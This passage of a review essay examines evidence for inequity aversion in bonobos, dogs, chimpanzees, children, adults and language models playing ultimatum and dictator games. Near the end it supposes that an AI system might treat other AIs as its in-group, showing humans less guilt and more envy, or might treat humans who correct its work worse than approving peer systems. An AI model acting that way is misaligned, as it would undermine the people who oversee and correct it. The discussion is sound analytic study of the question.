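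The bonobos refused in only 57 of 1,138 trials, but they refused more often when the partner got grapes. The researchers added the bonobo data from the 2009 token exchange by Bräuer and colleagues, for a total of nine bonobos and 2,027 trials. The odds of returning the token were 3.25 times as high when the rewards were equal, with an interval from 2.2 to 4.8. At that ratio, a bonobo that refuses 3 percent of the time when the rewards are equal would refuse about 9 percent of the time when its partner gets a better reward.

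The 2009 null result came from analysing three ape species together, and bonobos had refused the most of the three. Singling out bonobos after seeing those data makes a positive result more likely, so the new data are the fairer test, and they show the effect on their own (p = 0.008).

But the study tested only six bonobos, and its statistical model may make the result look firmer than it is. The model accounted for differences between bonobos in how often they refused overall, but not in how strongly they reacted to inequality, so a strong reaction in one or two could look like a general tendency. Radovanović and colleagues checked that the result held when they left out any single pair, but each bonobo belonged to several pairs, so this check never removed all of one bonobo's data. The token exchange also can't rule out social disappointment, because the bonobos saw the human hand over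 a grape only in the unequal condition.

For the second experiment, the team borrowed Engelmann's equipment and assigned three bonobos to the human distributor and three to the machine. The bonobos refused on 45 of the 501 trials analyzed. They refused most often when the machine gave better food to a partner. The odds of refusal in that condition were about 20 times those with the machine and no partner, 10 times those with the human and no partner, and 66 times those with the human and a partner. All three differences were statistically significant, but the exact ratios are unreliable because there were so few refusals.

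Social disappointment predicts almost the reverse of this pattern. Inequity aversion explains why the bonobos refused more often when a machine gave a partner better food. But it also predicts more refusals when a human did so, and refusals did not increase. Radovanović and colleagues therefore call the second experiment only partly consistent with inequity aversion. The result with the human is more puzzling because the same six bonobos had objected to unequal food from a human in the token exchange. The researchers say they have no plausible explanation, though they speculate that bonobos may accept whatever a human decides to give them.

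An equipment fault also complicates the result. In the first sessions with the machine and no partner, the better food did not drop on the empty side, so the team repeated those sessions. As a result, all three bonobos in the machine group had their partner sessions first. The faulty sessions gave very similar results, and refusals generally rose from session to session, so the order does not obviously explain the pattern. But the increase in refusals beside a partner comes from only three animals.

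Bonobos may therefore compare their food with a partner's, and if any ape does, bonobos are now the most likely to. The 2024 meta-analysis, which Engelmann also co-wrote, found no such effect across species. Testing a larger group of bonobos, each with both a human and a machine, would help show whether they are an exception.

### Dogs beside a dog, a box and an empty space

Pet dogs regularly take food from people with other dogs present, so an exchange with a human is less artificial for them than for any other animal. McGetrick and Range (2018) make this point in *Inequity aversion in dogs*, a review that describes most of the early experiments.

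Range and colleagues introduced the standard test, the paw task, in 2009. Two dogs from the same household sat side by side while an experimenter knelt in front of them with a bowl of food and asked each in turn for its paw. When one dog got bread and its partner got sausage, the dog with bread kept giving its paw. It also kept going when its partner got bread without giving a paw. But when only the partner got bread, the unrewarded dog soon stopped. It also licked its lips, yawned and scratched more, which are signs of stress.

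A dog may stop giving its paw when it gets no reward, regardless of what its partner gets, so Range and colleagues also tested unrewarded dogs alone. These dogs gave their paw more times than unrewarded dogs beside a rewarded partner. The researchers concluded that dogs have a primitive inequity aversion, in which they react to whether they get anything but not to how good the food is.

Even that overstates the result by the definition used for the apes and monkeys. A dog that stops giving its paw when it gets no reward loses no food and saves some effort. When stopping would have meant losing bread, the dogs carried on. The paw task therefore shows at most that an unrewarded dog stops working sooner when another dog gets food for the same work, not that dogs will give up food because of inequality.

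In *Inequity Aversion Negatively Affects Tolerance and Contact-Seeking Behaviours towards Partner and Experimenter* (2016), Brucks, Essler and colleagues repeated the task with 32 new dogs. According to McGetrick and Range, the pattern was the same, and the unrewarded dogs stopped even sooner than in 2009, perhaps because their partners now got the better food. After each condition, the two dogs could eat from a shared bowl of sausage. They spent less time eating together if one had just gone unrewarded, mainly because that dog kept the bowl to itself. The unrewarded dogs also spent less time near their partner afterwards and took longer to approach the experimenter.

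The dogs also ate together less after one had received poorer food than the other. This is better evidence of comparison than the paw-giving, because the dog given poorer food had received the same food in the equal condition, so a lack of reward can't explain the difference. Seeing the better food could still have made that dog keener on the sausage, even if it didn't care who had eaten the better food.

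The main problem with the paw task is the control condition in which the dog worked alone. To match the movement of food in the other conditions, the experimenter moved a piece towards the partner's empty place and then put it back in the bowl. A dog might take this as an offer and keep giving its paw in the hope of getting the food. In that case, the moving food made dogs continue for longer when they were alone, and the partner didn't make them stop early.

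McGetrick, Peters and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Perceived reward attainability may underlie dogs' responses in inequity paradigms*. In some sessions they put a cardboard box where the partner would sit. Each time the subject gave its paw, the experimenter dropped a piece of food through a hole in the box. The food disappeared, as it does when a partner eats it, but nobody benefited. They tested each of twenty pet dogs beside another dog, a box and an empty space, once with rewards and once without.

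The 20 dogs as a group showed no sign of inequity aversion. Unrewarded dogs stopped sooner than rewarded ones, but the difference didn't depend on what was beside them (p = 0.66). The researchers then selected the ten dogs that had given their paw fewer times beside a rewarded dog than beside an empty space, the pattern that earlier studies had treated as inequity aversion. These ten gave their paw about as often beside a rewarded box as beside a rewarded dog (p = 0.51), and fewer times beside the box than beside the empty space (p = 0.008).

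Selecting the ten dogs this way affects the two comparisons differently. Some dogs will have qualified because they happened to work unusually long beside the empty space, which makes the box look worse by comparison, so the p-value of 0.008 overstates the evidence. Other dogs will have qualified because they happened to stop unusually soon beside a partner. That should have made the partner look worse than the box, but the researchers found no reliable difference. A test of ten dogs could easily miss a modest effect, but a pilot study with 16 other dogs and a different experimenter also found no difference between a dog and a box.

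McGetrick and colleagues do not conclude that dogs lack inequity aversion. They point to the shared-bowl results and to experiments in which a partner was always present, either rewarded or unrewarded. In 2009, Range and colleagues found a weak tendency for unrewarded dogs to stop sooner beside a rewarded partner (p = 0.08), and Romero and colleagues later found a clearer difference with 14 dogs (p = 0.015). But the 2009 comparison may have the same flaw as the paw task's control. When neither dog was to get a reward, the experimenter still lifted a piece of food each time a dog gave its paw and then put it back, which could have encouraged the dogs to continue.

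Replacing the human has been less informative with dogs than with apes. In a 2017 experiment, pet dogs pressed a buzzer for food. In one version a visible human gave the commands and delivered the food, and in the other, hidden experimenters pushed it out from behind a curtain. In both versions, unrewarded dogs gave up about as soon with a rewarded partner as without one. But they showed more signs of stress when there was a partner, so the partner's food may have affected them without changing when they gave up.

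### Closeness to the partner

A subject's reaction to unequal treatment may depend on its relationship with the partner as well as on the partner's presence. In 2005, Brosnan, Schiff and de Waal compared chimpanzees with different shared histories. BioEd Online's *All's fair between friendly chimps* reported that chimpanzees that had lived together for more than 30 years ignored unequal treatment, while those from a group formed eight years earlier and those living in pairs reacted strongly. De Waal compared the long-established group to spouses, who do not keep track of every small favour.

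The chimpanzees' refusals may not have depended on how long the animals had known each other. The long-established animals all came from one group, which may have differed from the others in its habits, its hierarchy or its relationship with the humans who handed out the food. If chimpanzees refuse because they are disappointed in a human, a different relationship with those humans could explain the result even if the partner had no effect.

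Later findings, reported by McGetrick and Range and by Radovanović and colleagues, are mixed. In a 2015 study of chimpanzees, pairs that had lived together longer refused less often in the unequal condition, but a measure based on grooming, contact and proximity did not predict refusals. Bonobos in the token exchange tolerated inequality better with partners they groomed more, but not with partners they spent more time near. This grooming result is uncertain because the analysis had only a 28 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size.

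Other species show the opposite pattern. Dogs that slept in contact with their partner needed more commands before they would work beside it without a reward, which suggests they minded the inequality more. Male marmosets objected to it only when the partner was their mate.

An animal that stays calm when a close companion gets more may have noticed the difference and accepted it, or may never have made the comparison. We can't tell which from refusals. In the Fehr-Schmidt function, when the partner is ahead, a subject that feels no envy towards that partner behaves exactly like one that leaves the partner out of its reference group. The two can behave differently only when the subject is ahead, because the first may then act on guilt, but these experiments always put the subject behind or level.

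Being close to someone is therefore different from being in their reference group. If the 2005 result reflects closeness, chimpanzees protested least beside the companions they knew best. An animal or AI system firmly attached to humans might likewise pay little attention to whether those humans had more than it did. The marmoset results suggest that attachment could also have the opposite effect.

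### No human in the partner's place

In all of these experiments, the partner belongs to the subject's own species, and the human distributes the rewards or stays out of sight. The researchers replace the partner with an empty room or a box, never with a member of another species. If a bonobo objects when another bonobo gets a grape, its reference group may include other bonobos, but we don't learn whether it includes humans. Similarly, fair sharing among AI systems doesn't show whether they include humans in theirs.

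The human distributor has food, so an animal could in principle compare itself with the human. McGetrick and Range liken the experimenter to the proposer in an ultimatum game. But the experimenter doesn't eat the food, and in the paw task the bowl is there whether or not the partner gets anything. In Engelmann's apparatus, the piece the subject didn't get went into a trap, so the human gained nothing from giving the subject the poorer one. These experiments vary how the human treats the animal without varying how much the human has.

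These experiments do suggest that animals can have expectations about how a member of another species will treat them. The chimpanzees and macaques refused food from a human that they would have taken from a machine. The macaques already knew and got along well with the human distributor. Titchener and colleagues suggest that macaques might expect less from a stranger, or from someone they disliked, such as the vet. If so, an animal's history with a particular individual matters more than whether they belong to the same species. But expecting good treatment from a human is different from minding that the human has more.

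A limited search found no experiment in which the better-rewarded partner was a human or an animal of another species. The closest substitute is a study of jealousy in dogs, in which Cook and colleagues scanned dogs' brains while the owner either fed a realistic fake dog or put food in a bucket. In aggressive dogs, the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotional arousal, was more active when the fake dog got the food.

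The experiment suggests that the recipient matters to some dogs, and that it doesn't have to be alive. It may also mean that a dog's idea of a rival depends on appearance, though we can't tell from the scans whether the dogs responded to the fake dog's looks or to the sight of the owner feeding it. But the fake dog stood in for another dog, and the real dogs gave nothing up. Some other studies of jealousy in dogs may have used a human rival.

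A direct test would need two humans. One would distribute the food as usual, and the other would sit in the partner's place, return tokens and eat grapes. In the control condition, the second human would still sit there, but the grapes would go into a box. If the animal refused cucumber more often when the human ate the grapes, that would be evidence that it compared itself with humans, provided that merely watching someone eat didn't change its appetite. If it didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because captive animals have seen humans with better food all their lives and may have stopped reacting to it.

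## People: fairness across group lines and toward machines

People clearly compare themselves with a partner, starting early in childhood, though it is doubtful whether most animals do. Researchers have tested people with partners from their own group, partners from another group, and machines.

### Children who turn down treats

*Young children, but not chimpanzees, are averse to disadvantageous and advantageous inequities* (Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello, 2016) tested 64 children aged 3 and 4 and nine chimpanzees with the same method. The children objected when they got less than a partner they had worked with, and gave up rewards to even things out when they got more. They did neither in a non-social version of the task, so they were reacting to the partner and not just to the rewards. The chimpanzees objected to neither kind of inequality and tried to get as much as they could for themselves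 in both versions.

Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015), in *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. Two children of the same sex and similar age sat facing each other, and one of them could accept or reject a division of treats. Rejecting it left both with nothing, so a rejection, unlike a capuchin's refusal, made the outcome equal. Some divisions gave each child one treat. The unequal divisions gave the deciding child one treat and the peer four in half of the pairs, and the reverse in the other half.

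In all seven societies, children came to reject getting one treat when another child got four more often than they rejected an equal division. They did so by age 4 to 6 in the United States and Canada, but only by about 10 in Mexico. Only children in the United States, Canada and Uganda also came to reject getting four treats when the other child got one, and they began several years later.

Envy seems to develop almost anywhere, while guilt depends more on where a child grows up. Blake and colleagues suggest that children may refuse to accept less than a competitor to protect their relative standing, which needn't involve fairness. They consider several explanations for guilt, including that children may want a reputation as good partners, or that they may absorb norms of equal sharing, which are stronger in societies where strangers often trade. The Ugandan schools had frequent contact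 with Western teachers and researchers, who could have passed on such norms, but nobody has tested this.

The Fehr-Schmidt function does not easily explain why some children turned down the larger share. Accepting one treat against four is worth 1 − 3α, so a child rejects it if envy (α) is above 1/3. Accepting four against one is worth 4 − 3β, so a child rejects it only if guilt (β) is above 4/3, and Fehr and Schmidt thought even a guilt of 1 implausible. These children were more likely following a rule against taking more than their share, or trying not to look greedy, than weighing the size of the gap.

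Rejection meant a large loss, which may also explain why the two studies found guilt beginning at different ages. Blake and colleagues put it at about 8 in Western children, whereas Ulber and colleagues found it at 3 and 4. In Blake's game, a child could reach equality only by throwing away everything, including the peer's one treat. Ulber's children had also just worked with their partner, while the peer in Blake's game had done nothing.

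### How much envy and guilt vary among adults

In Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis of 85 estimates from 26 articles, envy averages 0.43 (95 percent interval 0.24 to 0.62) and guilt averages 0.29 (0.21 to 0.37), both clearly above zero. The individual estimates vary far more. About a quarter of those for envy are zero or negative, and envy exceeds guilt in only 44 of the 81 cases that include both. The two are also uncorrelated across the estimates, so how much a group of people minds being behind is a poor predictor of how much it minds being ahead.

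### What a group label does to envy and guilt

Most of those estimates come from games between strangers. *Group Identity and Social Preferences* (Chen and Li, 2008) tested whether people treat strangers differently when they share a group. Students at the University of Michigan viewed pairs of paintings by Klee and Kandinsky and were grouped by which painter they preferred. Members of each group then used online chat to help each other identify the painters of two more pictures. Next, each student divided tokens worth real money between two other people. When the two came from different groups, students gave more to the one from their own, by 32 to 38 percent of the tokens.

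The students then played two-person games with their own money at stake, deciding separately what they would do with a partner from each group. Chen and Li used these choices to estimate w, the weight a student puts on the partner's payoff:

$$u = (1-w)\,x_{\text{own}} + w\,x_{\text{partner}}$$

The weight may differ depending on whether the student is ahead or behind. With two players, this is the Fehr-Schmidt function in another form. The weight when ahead is the guilt parameter, and the weight when behind is the envy parameter with its sign reversed. Students in control sessions played the same games without any groups.

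| | Partner from own group | No groups | Partner from other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt | 0.474 | 0.427 | 0.323 |
| Envy | 0.008 | 0.049 | 0.112 |

These differences are large enough to change decisions. Suppose a student can take 100 tokens and leave the partner 20, or take 70 and leave the partner 70. The first option is worth 62 to the student with a partner from the same group, 66 when there are no groups, and 74 with a partner from the other group. The equal split is always worth 70, so the student chooses it except with an outsider. If the choice is instead between 50 tokens for the student with 100 for the partner, and 45 for each, a student whose envy exceeds 0.1 will give up 5 tokens to take 55 from the partner. Envy is that high only toward an outsider. These estimates are averages, so individual students often chose otherwise.

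In this experiment, students showed about a third less guilt toward outsiders than toward insiders, but more envy. If they had simply given outsiders less weight when comparing payoffs, both would have been weaker. Outsiders stayed in the reference group, but both differences worked against them. Chen and Li interpret the pattern as extra altruism toward one's own group, since students put 0.10 to 0.15 more weight on the partner's payoff when the partner was an insider, whether they were ahead or behind. On that reading, the group label changed students' goodwill toward the partner but not whether they compared themselves with the partner.

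Compared with the control sessions, which had no groups, students' guilt fell by 0.10 toward the other group and rose by only 0.05 toward their own. Pairs from different groups also had significantly lower expected earnings than pairs in the control sessions, but pairs from the same group did not have significantly higher ones.

The effect appeared even when the groups meant almost nothing. Assigning people by a coloured slip drawn from an envelope divided them as effectively as assigning them by their taste in paintings. Leaving out the chat and the token-sharing didn't weaken the effect either. With only the label, 56 percent of participants treated the two groups differently, compared with 39 percent after the full procedure. Still, many people ignored the labels, and Chen and Li cite an experiment by Charness and colleagues in which labels alone made no difference to cooperation.

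Students were also 19 percentage points more likely to reward a kind move by a member of their own group than by an outsider, and 13 points less likely to punish an unkind one. McLeish and Oxoby had found the opposite for punishment, with responders in bargaining games punishing unfair offers more when they came from their own group. Chen and Li suggest that the result depends on the game.

### Children and the other team

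Jordan, McAuliffe and Warneken studied whether children would give up something of their own to punish someone else's selfish sharing. Harvard Gazette's *Fighting unfairness* (2014) reports that 6-year-olds favoured members of their own group, but that 8-year-olds were more likely to step in whether or not the victim belonged to their group. Although the 8-year-olds had become impartial about whom to protect, they still punished selfish outsiders more harshly than selfish members of their own group, according to the study's abstract, which Bownds (2014) quotes in *Norm enforcement is biased from its emergence*.

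A sense of responsibility can reverse that bias. Neuroscience News' *Young children willing to punish misbehavior, even at personal cost* describes an experiment in which the youngest children were more than twice as likely to punish a misbehaving child from another group as one from their own. When the experimenters gave children a sheriff's badge, they punished their own group's member more. The children were punishing misbehaviour, not unequal sharing, so the result may not apply to how they divide treats.

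When children divide treats, group membership matters in some tasks but not in others. In *The Development of Intergroup Cooperation* (2022), Corbit, MacDougall and colleagues randomly gave 95 children aged 4 to 9 a red or green T-shirt. The child and a recipient shown in a photograph each got one candy. In some trials the child chose whether to keep an extra candy or throw it away, and in others whether to give it to the recipient or throw it away. Older children kept the extra candy less often. The recipient's team made no detectable difference (p = 0.50).

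The same children did favour their own team when the choice was about kindness. They were more likely to give a spider sticker to someone known to dislike it if that person was on the other team, and young boys did this most. Corbit and colleagues conclude that fairness and care develop separately and that only care is biased toward one's own group.

Differences in how children could achieve equality could explain some of the mixed findings. A child who throws away an extra candy becomes equal with the recipient but does the recipient no good, so goodwill toward the child's own team is no reason to do it. In an earlier study that Corbit and colleagues cite, 5- and 6-year-olds in Canada and Iran chose between an equal division and one that favoured themselves, and were more likely to choose equality with a child from their own group. But this doesn't explain all of Corbit's results. When children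 could give the extra candy to the recipient without giving up any of their own, goodwill should have led them to favour their own team, and they didn't.

The gap can also close when the child feels secure in the group. Park and Jin (2022), in *The sense of belonging reduces ingroup favoritism in children*, divided ninety 6-year-olds in Korea into a yellow and a green group. A third of them played an online ball-tossing game in which members of their group regularly threw them the ball. Another third got the ball once and then watched the others play for about two minutes, and the rest didn't play. Each child then had five stickers to share with a member of their own group and five more to share with a member of the other group. The table shows the average number of stickers they gave away.

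| | To own group | To other group |
|---|---|---|
| Included by own group | 2.30 | 2.33 |
| No game | 2.17 | 1.63 |
| Excluded by own group | 2.43 | 1.47 |

Inclusion raised what outsiders got without reducing what insiders got. Park and Jin suggest that children favour their own group to earn a place in it, and need to do so less once that place is secure. With 30 children in each condition, the sizes of the differences are uncertain, but the game's effect on the gap between insiders and outsiders was statistically significant (p = 0.028).

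### Unfair offers from a computer

Even a child on the other team is still a possible friend or rival, whereas a computer differs more from the person facing it. Sanfey and colleagues found in 2003 that people playing the ultimatum game accepted unfair offers from a computer more readily than the same offers from a person. Laursen, in *Some Are More Equal*, mentions a similar result alongside Brosnan's work on closeness among chimpanzees. Brosnan took both to mean that relationships matter when primates judge fairness.

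The computer result has other possible explanations. Responders react partly to a proposer's intentions, and they may not think a computer has any. The Leipzig chimpanzees may have made a similar distinction between a human and a machine. Or people may see no inequality if the computer has no use for the money. The result would show that people leave machines out of their reference group only if neither explanation held.

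### Who gets the machine's money

von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, tested whether it matters who benefits. They first went through the instructions of 160 earlier experiments on cooperation with machines and found that 132 told participants nothing about what happened to the machine's earnings. Then they ran their own experiment with 1,198 people, of whom 899 made decisions. Each faced either a human or a machine partner and made 30 choices between two divisions of money. Some played a dictator game. In the other game, the partner first made a move that could help or harm them. The researchers varied what they told participants about the machine's money.

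| Who receives the partner's money | Generous choices | Guilt |
|---|---|---|
| The human partner | 29.9% | 0.35 |
| Another participant, through a machine | 24.3% | 0.24 |
| The programmer, through a machine | 23.5% | 0.25 |
| Participants are not told | 14.5% | about 0 |
| The machine | 13.4% | about 0 |
| Nobody | 9.4% | about 0 |

With guilt of 0.35, a person who is ahead will pay up to about 54 pence to give the partner another pound. When the partner is a machine and a human behind it receives the money, that falls to about 32 pence, so people were somewhat less generous even though a person still benefited. When no person received the money, guilt and the tendency to return a kindness almost disappeared.

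People who were told nothing about where the money went acted as if the machine kept it. They may have believed what suited them. About 42 percent of them said afterwards that nobody got the money, compared with 18 percent of people who read the same instructions but had no decisions to make. Many earlier findings of weak generosity toward machines may therefore partly reflect what participants chose to believe about who got the money.

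The experiment shows that people want their generosity to benefit someone, and that they didn't regard this machine as a beneficiary. When the machine "earned" money, the researchers didn't pay it out, so a generous choice cost the participant money and helped nobody. Someone willing to share with any being that could benefit would have made the same selfish choices, so the experiment doesn't establish that people's guilt excludes machines.

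Envy hardly changed, at about 0.07 toward a human partner and between −0.04 and 0.12 toward the various machines. Von Schenk and colleagues conclude that people dislike being behind machines as much as being behind people, but envy of the human was so weak that it had little room to fall. Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo reached a different conclusion in *Rac(g)e Against the Machine?*, an experiment in which people worked less hard alongside robots than alongside other people, despite having the same financial incentives. When pay depended on each worker's own output, the researchers attributed much of this difference to a lack of envy toward robots, which may mean that people don't try to keep up with a machine as they would with a colleague.

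### Agreement with a human or an AI

People distinguish less between humans and machines when sharing costs them nothing. In *Comparing discriminatory behavior against AI and humans*, Zhuang, Deschrijver and colleagues (2025) asked 500 people to judge whether a cloud of dots contained more or fewer dots than a given number. The two numbers were always equal, so neither answer was right. Participants then awarded points, which they believed would become money, to another agent that had supposedly done the same task. Half believed the agent was a human and half believed it was an AI. They decided how many points it should get if its answer matched theirs and how many if it didn't.

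Zhuang and colleagues found that participants favoured an agent that had agreed with them about as strongly when it was an AI as when it was a human. On a scale from −12 to 12, where 0 means equal treatment, favouritism differed by 0.05 between the human and AI conditions, with an interval from −0.52 to 0.61. Participants' trust in AI and familiarity with it were unrelated to how they divided the points. The researchers had expected more discrimination against the AI.

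The experiment does not measure inequity aversion, because participants never awarded points to themselves and so had no points of their own to give up or compare. Participants also never had to choose between a human and an AI, so people who treated the two alike when they met only one might still favour the human if they had to choose. Zhuang and colleagues also did not make clear what an AI would do with money. They note that computing resources might suit an AI better, and that finding a resource useful to both humans and AI remains an open problem.

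Experience with a machine may narrow the gap between how people treat machines and how they treat humans, even when cooperation requires a sacrifice. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, report that people who can reward and punish overcome some of their bias against partners they assume to be machines.

### Why envy alone doesn't pass for fairness

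Economists use "inequity aversion" for objecting to getting less than others and for objecting to getting more, but most people would call only the second fair. In a set of online experiments, psychologists described an alien species to American adults and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, whether the aliens really cared about fairness. Aliens that got upset only when they earned less than others for the same work scored 3.5, while those that got upset only when they earned more scored 5.3. The gap remained when the aliens gave up money to avoid the inequality, and when both kinds of aliens gave up the same amount.

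These ratings make sense because someone who objects to getting less may care about fairness or may just want what the other person has, while objecting to getting more is hard to explain without some concern for fairness. Participants also rated aliens that objected only to getting less as much more envious than those that objected only to getting more, at 5.0 against 2.1.

People readily assume that objecting to getting less and objecting to getting more go together. Aliens described as disliking getting less but not minding getting more received a fairness rating of 3.3. When the psychologists left out the second detail, the rating rose to 6.3, as high as for aliens said only to dislike getting more. A report that an AI system rejects low offers from humans could mislead readers in the same way, because they would probably assume that it also objects when humans get the low offers. That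 assumption needs its own evidence, since envy and guilt are only loosely related even in people.

### What a system could learn from human conduct

An AI system that learned from what people do and write would often see people compare themselves with others and divide themselves into groups, but it wouldn't necessarily draw the group lines where people do. The students in Chen and Li's experiment favoured whoever shared their label. A system that copied this rule and treated "AI" as its own label would show less guilt and more envy toward humans than toward other AI systems. Participants in the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues favoured humans, and were generous to a machine mainly when a human would receive the money. A system that copied that rule would show guilt toward humans but little toward other AI systems.

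We can't tell from human conduct which of these rules a system would pick up, because a person who favours humans over machines follows both at once. The system might also copy Zhuang's participants and favour whoever agreed with it. It could then treat a human who kept correcting its work worse than a peer system that approved of everything.

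## Language models dividing money with humans and with other AI systems

An experimenter can change a language model's partner from a human to another AI system by changing a few words of the prompt. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) did this with the ultimatum game, in which the responder can reject an offer and leave both players with nothing. They tested six models with four sums from $10 to $10,000 and every combination of human and AI players, asking each question at least 50 times.

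The models were Google's Gemma 3, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Mistral 7B, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and two of Meta's Llama models, with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. All but GPT-5 mini ran on a laptop, so they were far from the strongest models of the time.

### Offers to humans and to other AI systems

In half of the prompts for proposers, a user asked for advice on what to offer. In the other half, the model divided the money between itself and either "a person" or "another artificial intelligence model". The table covers only the prompts where the model divides the money itself, because only those give it a payoff to compare with its partner's. The offers are percentages of the sum, calculated from the lines that Araujo and Uhlig fitted across the four sums.

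| Proposer | Offer to an AI, $10 | Offer to an AI, $10,000 | Offer to a human, $10 | Offer to a human, $10,000 | Average difference for a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 54 | 6 | 50 | 50 | +20 |
| Gemma | 50 | 5 | 11 | 29 | −8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 9 | 6 | 17 | 19 | +11 |
| Small Llama | 68 | 32 | 81 | 84 | +33 |
| Large Llama | 92 | 107 | 113 | 32 | −22 |
| Mistral | 57 | 48 | 78 | 57 | +15 |

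The figures above 100 for the large Llama come from fitting straight lines to offers that can't exceed the whole sum.

Four of the six models offered more to a human on average, and two offered less. All six differences are statistically significant, but that means less than it would in an experiment on people. Asking a model the same question 50 times mostly measures how consistently it answers that question, and Araujo and Uhlig used only one wording for each condition.

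Three of the models offered more to one kind of recipient when the sum was small and more to the other when it was large. DeepSeek offered a human half of any sum, while its offer to another AI fell from about half of $10 to 6 percent of $10,000. Gemma offered a human far less than an AI at $10 and considerably more at $10,000. The large Llama showed the opposite pattern, offering a human more than an AI when the sum was small and less when it was large.

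Fixed levels of envy and guilt can't on their own make a model offer a different share when the sum changes. In the Fehr-Schmidt function, multiplying every payoff by 1,000 multiplies the value of every outcome by 1,000, so the best split stays the same. A proposer's offers can still change with the sum if it expects responders to accept a smaller share when more money is at stake. In that case, the changes reflect the model's predictions about its partner, and the difference between its offers to humans and to AI systems may also reflect such predictions.

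The advice prompts give another reason for caution. The large Llama gave away nearly everything when it played for itself, but recommended offering only about 20 percent when a human would keep the rest. It may have been generous simply because it put little value on its own money. When the small Llama and Mistral played for themselves, they offered humans much more than they offered AI systems, but when they advised a user, the difference shrank to about one point.

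### The lowest share a model would accept

Araujo and Uhlig also asked the models for the lowest share they would accept as responders. Under the Fehr-Schmidt function, a responder with envy α rejects any share below α / (1 + 2α), so a lowest acceptable share t implies an envy of t / (1 − 2t). The table shows the shares for models playing on their own account, fitted at $10, and the envy each would imply.

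| Responder | Lowest share from an AI | Lowest share from a human | Implied envy toward an AI | Implied envy toward a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 19% | 27% | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Gemma | 19% | 12% | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0% | 1% | about 0 | about 0 |
| Small Llama | 23% | 69% | 0.4 | none possible |
| Large Llama | 2% | 7% | about 0 | 0.1 |
| Mistral | 46% | 47% | about 5 | about 8 |

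DeepSeek would reject an offer of $2.50 out of $10 from a human, who would then lose the other $7.50, but it would accept the same offer from another AI. If envy explains the difference, DeepSeek compares itself with humans as well as with other AIs, and it minds having less than a human more than it minds having less than another AI.

But a model could ask more of a human for reasons other than envy. A model trained on human text could have picked up people's habit of accepting unfair offers more readily from a computer than from a person. Envy can't explain the small Llama's demand. It asked a human for 69 percent of $10, 46 percentage points more than it asked of an AI, so it would reject an even split and leave both players with nothing. The players are equal either way, so rejecting the split would lose the model its half without reducing any inequality.

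The large Llama's demands depended on the sum being divided. The lowest share it would accept from a human fell from 7 percent at $10 to about zero at $10,000, while the lowest share it would accept from an AI rose from 2 percent to 53 percent. It demanded 25 points less from humans on average, but that average combines a slightly higher demand at $10 with a much lower one at $10,000.

Averaged over the four sums, none of the six models was deferential to humans, in the sense of both offering them more than other AI systems and demanding less of them. DeepSeek and the small Llama offered humans more and demanded more, while Gemma and the large Llama offered less and demanded less. GPT-5 mini and Mistral offered humans more and demanded about the same. Six models are too few to establish a rule, but this is what one would expect if a model had learned what split is normal with each kind of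 partner and used it both to make offers and to set demands.

These thresholds are also only statements about what a model would do, and attempts to turn such answers into coefficients can go wrong. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* reports an envy coefficient of 0.45 for Gemma, which would have made it reject every offer below 24 percent. But Gemma accepted any positive offer, which implies a coefficient of about zero.

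### Five consumer models

Gu (2026), in *Is AI Becoming More Human?*, repeated the experiment with ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro, and collected 6,832 answers from proposers and 8,532 from responders. The extremes of giving away most of the money or keeping nearly all of it disappeared, and all five models offered between 30 and 47 percent, much as people do. All five also offered 4 to 25 points more when the responder was human. The difference remained when the model was not acting for a human.

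In Gu's main result for responders, the models set their lowest acceptable share 11 to 26 points higher when they acted for a human than when they acted for themselves. They therefore bargained harder on a human's behalf, but this doesn't show that they demanded more from human proposers.

Gu calls the overall pattern "identity internalization" and suggests that training with human feedback leads models to behave as if they were human. The responder result seems to me to fit this explanation poorly, because a model that treated itself as human should have set the same threshold for itself as for a human user. A model trained to look after its users, with little interest in its own payoff, would show this gap between the two thresholds.

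### Fairness or fear of rejection

A generous offer in the ultimatum game can come from guilt or from a wish to have the offer accepted. If a proposer with no guilt believes that an AI will accept 1 percent and that a human will reject anything below 25 percent, it will offer the human 24 percentage points more than it offers the AI. That difference is within the range that Gu found.

The models' stated reasons support the same conclusion. In the rationales Araujo and Uhlig collected, the most common argument for a generous offer was that it reduced the risk of rejection, and "fairness" mostly came up as a way to get the offer accepted. In a revised version of the paper, Araujo and Uhlig conclude that even offers that look altruistic reflect this risk. They also warn that a model's stated reason may not be what produced its offer.

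Some offers make little sense as a way to avoid rejection. Mistral advised a user to keep $1 and give $9 to an AI, although Mistral itself would accept about half. The large Llama gave away nearly everything, and a proposer that gives away everything gains nothing if its offer is accepted.

The dictator game is a better test, because the recipient can't refuse. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) tested ten models on both games, with 150 answers per condition. Five of them, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, generally gave less when the other player couldn't reject the offer, so at least part of their generosity in the ultimatum game was strategic. The clearest case was DeepSeek-R1, which gave almost nothing as a dictator and, in its written reasoning for the ultimatum game, worked out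 how little it could offer without being refused. If the smaller DeepSeek in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment reasons in the same way, its even splits with humans were probably attempts to get its offers accepted.

The other five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave more in the dictator game than they offered in the ultimatum game. Polachek and colleagues interpret this as the models failing to distinguish the two games. But fear of rejection can't explain why these models shared money with someone who couldn't reject it.

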